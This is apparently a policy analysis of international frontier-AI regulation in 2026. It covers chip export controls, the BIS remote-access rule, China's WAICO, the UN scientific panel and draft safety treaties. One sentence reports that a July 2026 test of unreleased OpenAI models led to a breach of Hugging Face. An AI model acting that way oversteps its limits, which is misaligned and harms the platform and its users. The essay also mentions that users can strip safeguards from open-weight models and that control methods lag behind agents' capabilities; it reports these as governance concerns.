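Anthropic's Mythos brought a jump in hacking ability in April 2026. UK AISI does not claim to know whether open-weight models will repeat that jump, but if they do so after a lag of four to ten months, anyone will be able to download a comparable model between August 2026 and February 2027. From then on, a US rule would still bind Anthropic but would no longer cover every model with Mythos's abilities. Nobody could reverse the release, because a developer cannot withdraw a model once users have copied its parameters. Users can also remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot monitor what they do.

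Even if China adopted an American rule word for word, the usual compute thresholds could still miss capable Chinese models. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. That is below both the European threshold and the higher one in California and New York. The model scores about as well as xAI's Grok 4, which took about 86 times as much compute, according to an estimate that Epoch labels speculative. To cover Chinese models like this one, a rule would have to test what a model can do, regardless of how it was trained.

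Supporters of a US lead can reply that even a few months are valuable. American developers usually reach a new ability first, when its dangers are least familiar. If a rule requires them to test for it and warn others, defenders can prepare before uncontrolled copies spread. UK AISI describes the lag as time for this preparation. The argument is good for software flaws, many of which companies can repair in months, but weaker for dangers that take years to prepare for, which probably include new biological weapons.

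### Chip exports as leverage

To cover models built elsewhere, the United States needs other governments to adopt its rule. Some may copy it willingly. The European Union already has stricter law, however, and China regulates AI along different lines, so for those two the argument rests mainly on pressure. Export controls on chips are the strongest pressure available, and they could work like this:

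1. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists the chips it wants to control, mostly by performance.
2. Anyone who wants to send a listed chip to a restricted country or use, from the United States or from abroad, must apply for a licence.
3. The Bureau refuses the licence, grants it, or grants it on conditions. A frontier AI rule would be one of the conditions.
4. The buyer accepts the condition if obeying it costs less than doing without the chips.

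A shortage strengthens the seller's position. Chipmakers could not keep up with demand in 2026, and the Center for a New American Security in Washington argued that this gave the United States greater leverage (CNAS, 2026).

The last step is the weakest one when applied to China, because a buyer with other sources of computing power can refuse the condition. Chinese developers have access to smuggled chips, rented chips and chips made in China.

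Epoch AI estimated that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s had been smuggled, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The interval is wide largely because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. The estimate combines two methods. The first started with court cases and press reports, which described nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents leaving legal supply chains. Epoch adjusted that count for false allegations and for undetected cases, assuming that journalists and authorities find about a quarter of the total. The second method used the Chinese resale market, multiplying the likely number of sellers by the likely volume each sold. The two methods gave 530,000 and 700,000.

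Renting chips has been easier because it was generally legal. A Chinese company could train a model on American chips in Malaysia without importing any. In January 2025 the analyst Dylan Patel said on *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a ChinaTalk podcast about export controls, that TikTok's owner, ByteDance, was one of the largest cloud customers of Oracle and Google. In *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, Singh cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

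China's own chips are the weakest of its alternatives. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only about 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. The Institute for Progress attributes the shortage to American and allied controls on chipmaking equipment, so in this respect the controls are working. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Huawei still overtook Nvidia on paper as China's leading source of AI computing power, because official Nvidia exports to China had paused.

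China can also decline chips it is allowed to buy. Washington lifted its restrictions on Nvidia's H20 chip in July 2025, and China then restricted its import. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the H200 was the most advanced chip China could buy under licence and that there had been "a paucity of orders". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he thought China's own chips were "probably many years behind". A government that passes up better chips to build its own industry seems unlikely to accept American supervision of its developers in return for more chips.

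### The controls of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 BIS moved to stop companies from getting around chip controls by renting computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides large amounts of computing power to a company based in China or another restricted country, or to a subsidiary of such a company. If a data centre will not provide information about its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

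The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", about as much as 750 H100 or H200 chips provide, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40 per cent of their peak speed in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, 750 H100s perform about 3 × 10^17 operations per second. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take more than ten years, and one the size of Kimi K2.5's would take about seven months. The limit therefore rules out the largest training runs, but a company willing to wait several months could stay below it and still train a model close to the best that China had at the start of 2026.

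US pressure works better on third countries than on China. The rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for American companies that report regularly. The Commerce Department can impose import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion, or put companies on the Entity List, its trade blacklist. A week earlier, as a scandal over diverted Nvidia chips grew, Malaysia's trade minister had announced that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. These governments have fewer alternatives than China, so the United States could probably get them to accept safety conditions too.

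But none of these controls depends on how a developer behaves or what rules China adopts, so they give China no reason to change its rules. A Chinese company that tested its models thoroughly and reported every incident would face the same restrictions as one that did neither. To use chips as leverage for a frontier AI rule, Washington would have to offer access in return for compliance, which would mean supplying a rival it is trying to hold back.

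China can also retaliate, including through its hold on rare earths. Its foreign ministry accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security" and promised "necessary measures", according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. The administration was already wary of a clash. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips, to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026).

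The best defence of the controls is that they can work even when some are evaded. They have helped to hold China to about a tenth of the world's AI computing power, and the November rule could remove much of the computing power it rents. Congress may tighten the controls further. On 12 November three House committee chairmen asked for four export control measures in the annual defence bill, according to National Herald's *US tightens AI chip curbs to block China’s remote access*. These would let Congress review licences to sell advanced chips to China, have the Commerce Department track AI chips after sale, press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American controls, and write limits on remote access into law. The existing and proposed controls may lengthen the period in which American rules cover the most dangerous models. They do not create a rule in China, and by the end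 of 2026 Washington had not offered China chips in exchange for one.

### Speed and reversal

One government can act quickly. The November rule took effect three days after BIS released it, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, two months later. The European Union, by contrast, could not fine frontier developers until two years after it passed its AI Act.

Even a single government can be slow when its departments disagree. Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its records in May 2025. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list the following month. In November 2026 Commerce had still not put Megaspeed on the Entity List, and Bessent publicly complained that the department had acted late.

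A larger difficulty is that American measures often don't last. President Biden's order on frontier AI lasted fifteen months before President Trump revoked it. BIS published Biden's AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, never enforced it, and formally withdrew it in November 2026. BIS also began to require licences for the H20 chip in April 2025, and the administration lifted the restriction three months later. All of these were executive measures, which a president can adopt quickly but which do not bind the next president. A statute would last longer, because repealing it takes another act of Congress, but Congress has not yet passed a frontier AI law.

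Reversals also make other countries less likely to follow. A government that copies an American rule has to change its own law, and its companies have to spend money to comply. If the next president may drop the American rule, it makes sense to wait. Reversals also weaken American pressure, because a country that expects Washington to relax a control has less reason to give in to it.

A supporter of a US lead could answer that countries leave treaties too, and that even a temporary rule is worth having when new models appear every few months. A rule that lasted one presidential term would cover many generations of models. Some policies also survive a change of government in a weaker form. In March 2025, the Stimson Center's *The Uncertain Future of AI Regulation in a Second Trump Term* predicted that Trump would restore parts of Biden's order. In June 2026 he revived government testing of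 models before release, but only as a voluntary scheme, which gives other countries little to copy.

### Would a rule on American companies help China?

US leadership on regulation also requires a government willing to bind its own companies, and at the end of 2026 the United States did not have one. The main objection to binding only American developers is that it would help China. American companies would spend time and money on compliance while their Chinese competitors would not, so the American lead in AI would shrink. The United States would then lose business and military advantages, and its rule would cover fewer of the strongest models.

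The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, said that DeepSeek's progress was pushing the US government to put innovation first and ease regulation. Bessent said in November 2026 that American laboratories had to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

The lower prices of Chinese models partly support the objection. Using advertised prices, UK AISI calculated that one long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek's V4-Pro, both Chinese models. A rule that made American models more expensive or delayed their release could push more customers towards Chinese ones. So far, lower prices have not brought Chinese companies comparable sales. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of the AI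 revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, so American developers have some room to bear costs that their rivals avoid.

A rule's effect on the US lead depends on whether it delays each release by a fixed time or slows the rate of progress. If the United States is four months ahead and a rule adds a month of testing before every release, the lead in released models falls to three months and stays there, because each new model is a month late. If the rule instead slows American progress by 10 per cent, the lead shrinks by a tenth of a month every month and disappears after 40 months. Testing, published safety frameworks and incident reports mostly cause fixed delays, while limits on training compute can slow the rate of progress.

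A lead of months therefore leaves time for some caution. Making the 30 days of government access in the June 2026 order compulsory would use up about a quarter of a four-month lead. The actual loss may be smaller, because a developer can keep working on its next model while the government tests the current one. Some Chinese progress may also come from distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. If so, a later American release would also delay the Chinese models trained on its outputs.

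The Stimson Center adds that an accident could provoke a public backlash against American technology companies, and that people's trust in AI models affects whether they use them. It also points out that China is catching up despite its own strict safety regulation. This comparison is of limited help, because China's binding rules mostly concern content and public services and place little burden on a developer while it is training a model.

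Fear of China is a poor reason to reject modest duties on developers, but a much better reason to reject severe ones. If a rule stopped developers from training stronger models until they could show those models to be safe, they might need years to satisfy it, and the United States would lose its lead within months. Export controls could slow China in the meantime, but it already has computing power on the scale of several frontier developers. The United States would have little reason to keep such a rule unless China also stopped training stronger models.

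## Must China and the European Union be parties?

A rule strict enough to stop American developers from training stronger models would last only if China accepted a similar one. Supporters of a three-party arrangement make a broader claim: no frontier AI rule will work unless it binds the United States, China and the European Union. Their argument has four premises:

1. Harm from frontier AI crosses borders.
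2. A state that restrains its own developers fears losing ground to states that do not.
3. A state can check whether others comply only if it has access to their territory.
4. Governments regard a rule written by one foreign power as illegitimate and will not enforce it.

All four arguments are at least partly true, but they support including different parties. The fear of losing ground and the need for access are reasons for a deal between the United States and China alone, while concern about legitimacy is a reason to include far more than three parties.

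### Testing the premises

A model in one country can attack computers in another, and a developer cannot recall an open-weight model after people abroad have downloaded it. A rule must therefore cover every developer able to build a dangerous model. Nearly all of these developers are American or Chinese, and the European Union has far less computing power than either country. If the United States and China both kept to a rule, it would protect Europeans from most dangerous models whether or not the Union signed it.

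Harm also depends on what people do with a model, and the United States and China cannot prevent misuse on their own. Singer (2026), a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gives the example of physical security at biological laboratories, which would have to improve worldwide. He still thinks the two countries must lay the foundation for everyone else.

The fear of losing ground gives the United States a reason to want China to sign an agreement but almost no reason to want the European Union to, because it applies only to rivals that are close behind. American opponents of regulation warn that China will catch up, not that the French company Mistral will. Europe could also matter if developers could move there to avoid rules elsewhere, but its law on frontier AI is already stricter than anything in force in the United States.

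Whether a state needs access to foreign territory to check compliance depends on the rule. Anyone can download an open-weight model and test it, as Britain's AI Security Institute did with China's GLM-5.2. Outsiders cannot check a limit on training this way, because they cannot see what happens inside a data centre or what a company keeps in-house. Most of the relevant data centres are in the United States and China, so those two countries would have to admit inspectors or accept some substitute for them.

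The premise about legitimacy is the least certain. Companies obey many rules they consider illegitimate. Meta refused to sign the European Code of Practice, but the AI Act still binds it. Governments have more freedom to refuse, and China has made clear it does not want an American order. At the Shanghai AI conference in July 2026, President Xi said AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country", as quoted in The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). But India or Brazil could make the same complaint about a rule written by three powers, and adding the European Union would not answer it.

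The argument therefore shows that China must be a party to any lasting rule that restricts what developers may build. It does not show that the European Union must also be a party, so the EU's inclusion has to depend on what it can contribute.

### What China has proposed

Only China's government can make Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot test a model before publishing it. American chip controls have not given Washington that power. It is less clear whether Beijing wants to use its authority to support a shared rule for frontier AI. Its proposals to other countries concern access to AI much more than limits on it.

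China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, three days after the White House released its own AI plan. It has thirteen points, most of them about cooperation on infrastructure, data, open-source software, energy use, technical standards and training for developing countries. On safety, China called for risk assessments, a system for testing models, and information sharing about threats. China proposed no compute threshold, binding duty on developers or means of enforcement. It also endorsed the United Nations as the main forum.

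Premier Li Qiang proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, or WAICO, at the same conference. Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026). *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), published by SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, listed 37 members in August. India, the United States and every member of the European Union were absent. An article on Ludovika, a Hungarian university's website, called it surprising that only ten of Africa's 55 states had signed at first, given China's influence there. Three more had joined by August.

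WAICO is close to starting work, as its agreement needs only three ratifications to enter into force. In early November, China became the first country to ratify it, according to Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported 38 founding members. The Russian broadcaster Vesti reported that Russia's government accepted the agreement by decree later that month, so at most one more ratification is needed.

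Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, reviewed the WAICO agreement article by article. WAICO will have a Council and a Secretariat. The Council decides by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. WAICO's functions include matching countries that need AI with suppliers, training people, supporting open-source software, and coordinating national strategies, rules and technical standards. WAICO may deal only with civilian AI. Companies and individuals may give it money if the Council approves.

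None of these functions requires members to regulate developers. Magliveras thinks the organisation may one day issue binding principles without a new treaty. Even then, those principles would not bind American companies. The Council's members, who mostly import AI, would also have to agree to restrict the models they joined the organisation to obtain.

### Does WAICO serve Chinese influence?

Many Western analysts see WAICO mainly as an instrument of Chinese influence. *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026) describes a shift in Chinese diplomacy from building infrastructure and setting technical standards to remaking the norms and institutions of AI governance. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) warns that if more countries regulate AI as China does, Chinese companies will find it easier to export their models, and American companies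 will face higher costs and awkward political choices.

CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), published by an institute of Asian studies in Bratislava, contains two different versions of this view. Michael Caster of the free-speech organisation ARTICLE 19 argues that WAICO can be useful to Beijing without replacing existing forums. It can train officials and bring governments together until state control of information seems normal, and its members can then defend that approach at the UN. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at the institute, thinks it may be a mistake to see WAICO as a rule-making body at all. On the evidence so far, it seems to her mostly to group together training and technology projects that China already ran with individual countries. She thinks Chinese norms might spread more through cheap open-weight models and the infrastructure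 around them than through documents.

Blablová's reading fits the agreement better, since its most concrete provisions concern the supply of AI. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts at a closed meeting in July 2026 had a similar impression. They noted that WAICO had no Western members and called it "more of an optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. Caster is concerned about what WAICO could become over a decade, which cannot be judged from its first six months.

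A government that seeks influence can still have an interest in preventing a catastrophe, so the question of influence matters less for a frontier AI rule than it seems. The United States also openly wants to spread its own technology. WAICO suggests that China expects to help write international rules and would be unlikely to adopt a text it did not help draft, but it is not evidence that China would accept limits on its own developers. Tanner and colleagues report that the experts disagreed even on whether Chinese policymakers would take catastrophic risk seriously before they saw evidence of artificial general intelligence. Some thought that recent American models had already begun to change policymakers' minds.

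### What American and Chinese documents have in common

One way to look for a possible deal is to compare what China and the United States have each written for their own public. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares 30 Chinese and 14 American documents collected in April 2024. It was presented at FAccT, a computer science conference on fairness and accountability. Most of the documents dated from 2023 or later, and they included national regulations, standards, company white papers and technical papers on new models. The researchers left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country told its domestic audience.

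The researchers read each document in its original language and sorted passages by type of risk and type of governance, using categories adapted from an archive at Georgetown University. This produced 430 passages, 241 of them Chinese. Two of the researchers then separately graded how far the two countries agreed in each category and resolved their differences by discussion. "Strong" meant that most or all of the material agreed, "moderate" that it overlapped but with important differences, and "weak" that most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or emphases.

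| Overlap | Risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; bringing stakeholders together |
| Moderate | Lack of robustness; bias; models that people cannot interpret; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; controls on inputs such as data and computing power; liability; pilot schemes |

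Siddiqui and colleagues were optimistic. They recommended government talks on testing models for abilities relevant to national security and on keeping such models from terrorists and criminals. They suggested separate talks on technical standards, limited to the safety of commercial products.

The results are useful for choosing what to discuss, but they are weak evidence that the two governments could agree on a frontier rule. The strongest agreement was on matters that require neither side to give anything up, such as saying that AI should be reliable or that experts and companies should meet. The overlap was weak on input controls, disclosure and risk assessments, which would be central to many treaties on frontier AI.

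American and Chinese documents can also use the same risk category for different purposes. Both mention chemical hazards, for example. In American documents, the question is whether a model makes a chemical weapon easier to build than an internet search would. A Chinese state-linked research institute tested for hazardous chemicals as a kind of illegal content, grouped with gambling and pornography. China's standards committee TC260 mentioned chemical and biological weapons in one draft of its generative AI standard and removed the passage from a later one. Negotiators who agreed to "test for chemical risks" would still have to decide which test they meant.

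The United States and China both want to keep outsiders from stealing the parameters of their models, but each may see the other as a likely thief. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore propose that the two governments concentrate on hackers who work for neither.

The choice of documents also limits the results. Government agencies and the White House supplied 161 of the 189 American passages. The most important source was President Biden's executive order, which President Trump has since revoked, as the study acknowledges. Companies supplied nearly half of the Chinese passages, and the Chinese documents included two AI laws that scholars had drafted but no legislature had passed. Since 2024, China's official guidance has moved closer to the old American position by listing weapons of mass destruction and loss of control among AI's risks, while the American government has moved away from binding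 duties.

Poor overlap between policy documents would not have ruled out a deal either. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to prevent accidental nuclear detonations while they disagreed about almost everything else. A deal depends on what each side would gain and whether each trusts the other to keep it, and comparing the documents shows neither.

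### The case against any safety treaty

McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, reject the idea that China could be a useful party at all. They published their essay in January 2025 on Lawfare, an American website about law and national security. Keegan McBride taught AI policy at Oxford, and Adam Thierer works at the R Street Institute. Dialogue about AI safety seems wise to them, but they think it would be foolish for the United States to accept formally binding limits. Their reasons are these:

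- **Countries do not agree on what "safe" means.** Even people within one country disagree about how an AI model should behave. In the United States, limits on models might also restrict speech that the First Amendment protects.
- **Illiberal states are unlikely to join.** China had recently refused to endorse a non-binding blueprint for the responsible military use of AI.
- **Nobody could check compliance.** Inspectors of nuclear weapons look for rare and bulky materials. Inspectors of AI would probably need deep access to models, data and code, which companies and governments would refuse to give.
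- **States cheat when their security is at risk.** A treaty would then bind only the United States, and its rivals would use the time to catch up or overtake it.

The objection about definitions is the easiest to answer, because governments can sign a treaty without agreeing on how every model should behave. Two governments could agree that no company may release a model that gives terrorists practical help with a biological weapon, while still disagreeing about political speech. They would need a common test, which the comparison of documents suggests would be hard to establish, but this is a much narrower problem than agreeing on values.

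China turned down the blueprint, but it has joined other agreements on AI. It signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023. In November 2026 Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, a subject close to the blueprint's, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The agreement is weak evidence that China would join a treaty, because it is known mainly from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's account, and he described no way of checking it.

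McBride and Thierer's argument about compliance is stronger. Large training runs need thousands of advanced chips in a few very large buildings, which makes them easier to monitor than most software. But McBride and Thierer expected the cost of a strong model to fall, and Kimi K2.5 supports that expectation. Moonshot trained it with less computing power than any American or European threshold for extra duties. A treaty limited to monitoring large data centres would miss models like this one.

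The possibility of cheating is a reason to write a treaty carefully, but not always a reason to refuse one. A treaty can let the United States stop complying if it finds that China has cheated. Whether this protects the United States depends on how quickly it would detect the cheating. An American lead of several months would survive if inspectors discovered a secret training run within weeks, but not if they needed a year.

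The essay is weakest on its alternative, that the United States should stay ahead. A better American model can help defenders, but it does not stop a Chinese developer from publishing an older model that anyone can use for attacks. In early 2025 McBride and Thierer could reasonably play down such attacks. They cited research suggesting that AI was unlikely to create new chemical, biological or nuclear threats, and pointed to its value in cyber defence. Anthropic's Mythos has since made cyberattacks harder to dismiss. An American lead gives defenders a few months to prepare, but only China's cooperation could keep Chinese models with the same abilities from being published afterwards.

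The paper also warns that treaties could give autocracies a chance to weaken international norms. The United States has not prevented this by staying away. China gathered 38 members for WAICO without American participation and did not have to negotiate the agreement's text with Washington.

### How the European market exports rules

The European Union has few frontier developers to restrain, but it has a large market. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named its power over foreign companies the "Brussels effect". It works in three steps:

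1. A foreign company accepts a European rule so that it can sell in Europe.
2. It applies the rule everywhere if keeping a separate European version would cost more.
3. It then has a reason to support similar rules at home, so that its competitors carry the same costs. Foreign governments may also copy the European text.

How much a European rule on frontier AI affects other countries depends on what it requires. A developer usually trains one model for the whole world. If European law makes it test that model for dangerous abilities or protect it against theft, customers in Brazil and Japan benefit as well. A rule on how a chatbot labels its answers has much less effect abroad, because the company can limit the change to users in Europe.

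Even when the European Union's market power works, it applies only to companies that want to sell in Europe. It does not reach a Chinese developer that serves only China, or any army. It is also weaker before a model goes on sale, so the Union may act too late to prevent dangers that arise during testing. In July 2026 a test of unreleased OpenAI models led to a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Participants in the meeting summarised by Tanner and colleagues noted this with alarm.

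A company can also stay out of the European market, and McBride and Thierer say that many AI companies have refused to release models to consumers there. Withholding a model protects the European market from it but does not protect people elsewhere.

### Is Europe's influence weakening?

The European Union has become more cautious about regulating AI. In the summer of 2026 it postponed the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems, such as those employers use to choose staff, by 16 months. Governments that were thinking of copying the Act now have a reason to wait. But the postponement did not cover the duties on frontier developers, and the Commission gained the power to fine those developers that August. The postponement is therefore better evidence of doubts about the Act as a whole than of a retreat on frontier AI.

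A second change is more worrying for the Brussels effect, which relies on sellers needing the European market more than Europeans need the product. In June 2026 the American government cut off foreign access to two of Anthropic's strongest models. The European Union joined Pax Silica, the American supply-chain group, the same month, and Tanner and colleagues report that many of the group's members wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American frontier models. A regulator that fears losing a model altogether will hesitate to order the developer to withdraw it.

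It is hard to tell how much Europe has influenced frontier AI rules elsewhere. California and New York require safety frameworks and incident reports, as the European Code does. But leading companies had already written safety frameworks, and promised more at Seoul in 2024, before the Commission published the Code, so the states may have copied the companies rather than Brussels. Europe's clearest influence is its direct effect on the American developers that signed the Code.

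### The Dutch machines

Europe's other source of power is the Dutch company ASML's monopoly on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. Chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States need these machines, so the monopoly is one of the few ways Europe could put pressure on Washington as well as Beijing. ASML has never delivered one of these machines to China because the Dutch government has not licensed the export.

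Three facts limit how useful this power is to the European Union. The Dutch government, not the Commission, issues the licences, so the Union cannot offer or withhold the machines by itself. The machines also contain American parts, including a light source developed in San Diego, so the United States can also restrict their export under its own law. Finally, refusing to sell a machine affects only the chips that a factory would have made years later, not the chips already in data centres or the models already trained on them.

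The Netherlands joined Pax Silica at the same time as the European Union. It is therefore more likely to use its chipmaking machines to support an American policy on supply chains than a European rule on AI safety. That could change if the United States tried to limit AI training worldwide. A ten-year limit would depend on who could build new chip factories, so it would require Dutch cooperation.

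### A deal without the European Union

The simplest argument for leaving the Union out is that the United States and China have already started without it. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December. In September they agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that they also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November. These steps are small, but no three-party talks have produced as much.

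Two parties also have fewer interests to reconcile. The Union would probably raise concerns about fundamental rights, copyright and large-scale manipulation in the talks. China would resist some of them, and an American administration that considers European regulation excessive would resist others. A narrow agreement, such as one on models that can attack power stations, might fail because of a dispute over privacy, a subject on which even American and Chinese documents have little in common.

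Europe could benefit from such an agreement without signing it. If the United States and China kept dangerous models from release, Europeans could not download them. The AI Act would still apply to whatever American and Chinese companies sold in Europe.

Leaving the Union out would cause problems, however, especially for more ambitious rules. If Washington and Beijing agreed to keep reports of AI incidents secret, an American company might still have to send the same reports to the European Commission under European law. A limit on the size of training runs would raise a bigger problem, because the United States and China would need the Union to enforce it in Europe. European governments would have little reason to stop Mistral or a new competitor from exceeding a limit that the Union had no part in setting, and Europeans could see it as a pact that protects the lead of American and Chinese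 companies.

A rule on dangerous models needs China's participation, but whether it needs the European Union's depends on what the rule does. The United States and China could set up a hotline or make a promise about military decisions without the Union. A lasting limit on training would require European enforcement and control over Dutch chipmaking machines. The Union could join such a limit after the United States and China had agreed on the main terms, provided that they left room for it to change some of them.

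### The wider circle at the United Nations

If legitimacy requires giving every country a say, the United Nations is the obvious forum. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel to assess the evidence on AI and a Global Dialogue where governments discuss it.

The panel has 40 members from all the UN's regions. Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa chair it. In its first report, presented in July 2026, the panel found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling the agents lagged behind. It also warned that policymakers who wait for clear evidence may act too late. According to Tanner and colleagues, the chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought advice would politicise the evidence.

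That restraint could make the panel useful to a smaller group of negotiators. The United States and China would not want to rely on each other's assessments of a model's dangers, but neither would have to if both accepted the panel's findings. The European Union's representative in Geneva similarly spoke of the need for a credible, independent scientific baseline.

The Global Dialogue held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. All 193 UN member states could take part, alongside companies, researchers and civil society. The US administration rejects UN governance of AI but sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

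In the more than 1,500 written submissions received beforehand, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help with skills, infrastructure and access. Most other groups put safety first. The governments' priority is reasonable for countries that have no frontier developers and fear being left behind, but it makes it harder for a wider group to agree on a frontier rule. A forum of 193 governments would probably spend most of its effort on sharing AI, and many of them could see a strict limit on the best models as another way of withholding it.

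The UN bodies also cannot bind anyone. Magliveras writes that the current UN initiatives cannot lead to binding AI law and that nobody there is discussing a treaty. He considers this a failure because he thinks only global regulation can deal with a technology that private companies develop. He also thinks this failure leaves room for organisations such as WAICO.

Participants in the July meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarised had more modest hopes. One compared the UN to an orchestra conductor, coordinating existing institutions. The participants expected little of substance from the General Assembly unless the United States and China first cooperated on specific problems, such as how to respond when someone misuses an open-weight model. The panel has a three-year mandate, but the Dialogue so far has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

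## What the proposed agreements would restrict and how compliance would be checked

President Trump and President Xi agreed in 2026 to discuss AI incidents, but they proposed no limit on what developers may build. Researchers outside government had already drafted several such limits. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would let public institutes pause work on a dangerous model. A draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, would ban large training runs. The Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, would only require developers to test the largest models before release and to report serious incidents.

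### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the proposals published since 2023 and then added their own. Their treaty would set a compute threshold and allow training above it only under supervision. It would cover companies and governments, and civilian and military models. Supervision would work like this:

1. AI safety institutes or other public bodies test the model at intervals during its development, with access to its inner workings as well as its answers.
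2. Accredited private auditors check how the developer manages risk and protects the model from theft.
3. Cloud companies report how much computing power their customers use, so that a developer can't quietly pass the threshold on rented chips.
4. If the institutes find the risk unacceptable, the states in the treaty make the developer pause.

Only a state could carry out the institutes' decision, and Scholefield and colleagues name no penalty for a state that refuses. They consider trade and a share of AI's benefits the most promising incentives to join, and a state that broke the rules could presumably lose both.

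The tests are not yet good enough to rely on so heavily. Britain's AI Security Institute has said that the tests cannot certify a model as safe. A model that fails a biology test would probably be little help to a terrorist, but one that passes may not be much help either, because making a weapon takes more than answering questions. Luca Righetti, whose argument Scholefield and colleagues discuss, therefore wants tests that would persuade a sceptical policymaker, such as a controlled trial of whether a model helps non-experts to make a bioweapon. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would instead require developers to show that a model is safe, though both admit that nobody can yet fully explain how a model reaches its conclusions.

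When test results are unclear, Righetti's approach lets development continue, while Miotti and Wasil's stops it. The Conditional Treaty is less clear, because it requires the institutes to be convinced that a model's risk is acceptable but requires a pause only if they find that it is not.

The institutes would also have to accept one another's results. The most intrusive tests may require a security clearance, so an institute might be able to run them only on its own country's models. Britain and the United States have tested Anthropic and OpenAI models together, but they are close allies. Under the treaty, the United States might have to accept a Chinese institute's assessment of an unreleased Chinese model.

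### MIRI's ban on large training runs

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, do not think that testing is enough. By superintelligence they mean AI substantially smarter than people at every intellectual task. They argue that developers do not know how to control it, and that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify stopping. Their draft has four main rules:

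- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP.
- Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring, and may use only approved methods.
- Nobody may keep computing power equal to more than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.
- Researchers may not work on making general AI models more capable, or on anything that would make the agreement harder to verify.

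People could continue to use existing models, and developers could still build specialised ones, for example for self-driving cars.

The United States and China would form an Executive Council to run the agreement, with a technical body to coordinate inspections. Other powerful states could join the Council later, as could states with special leverage over AI development, such as the Netherlands with its chipmaking machines. But Scher and colleagues want to keep the Council small so that it can change the rules quickly.

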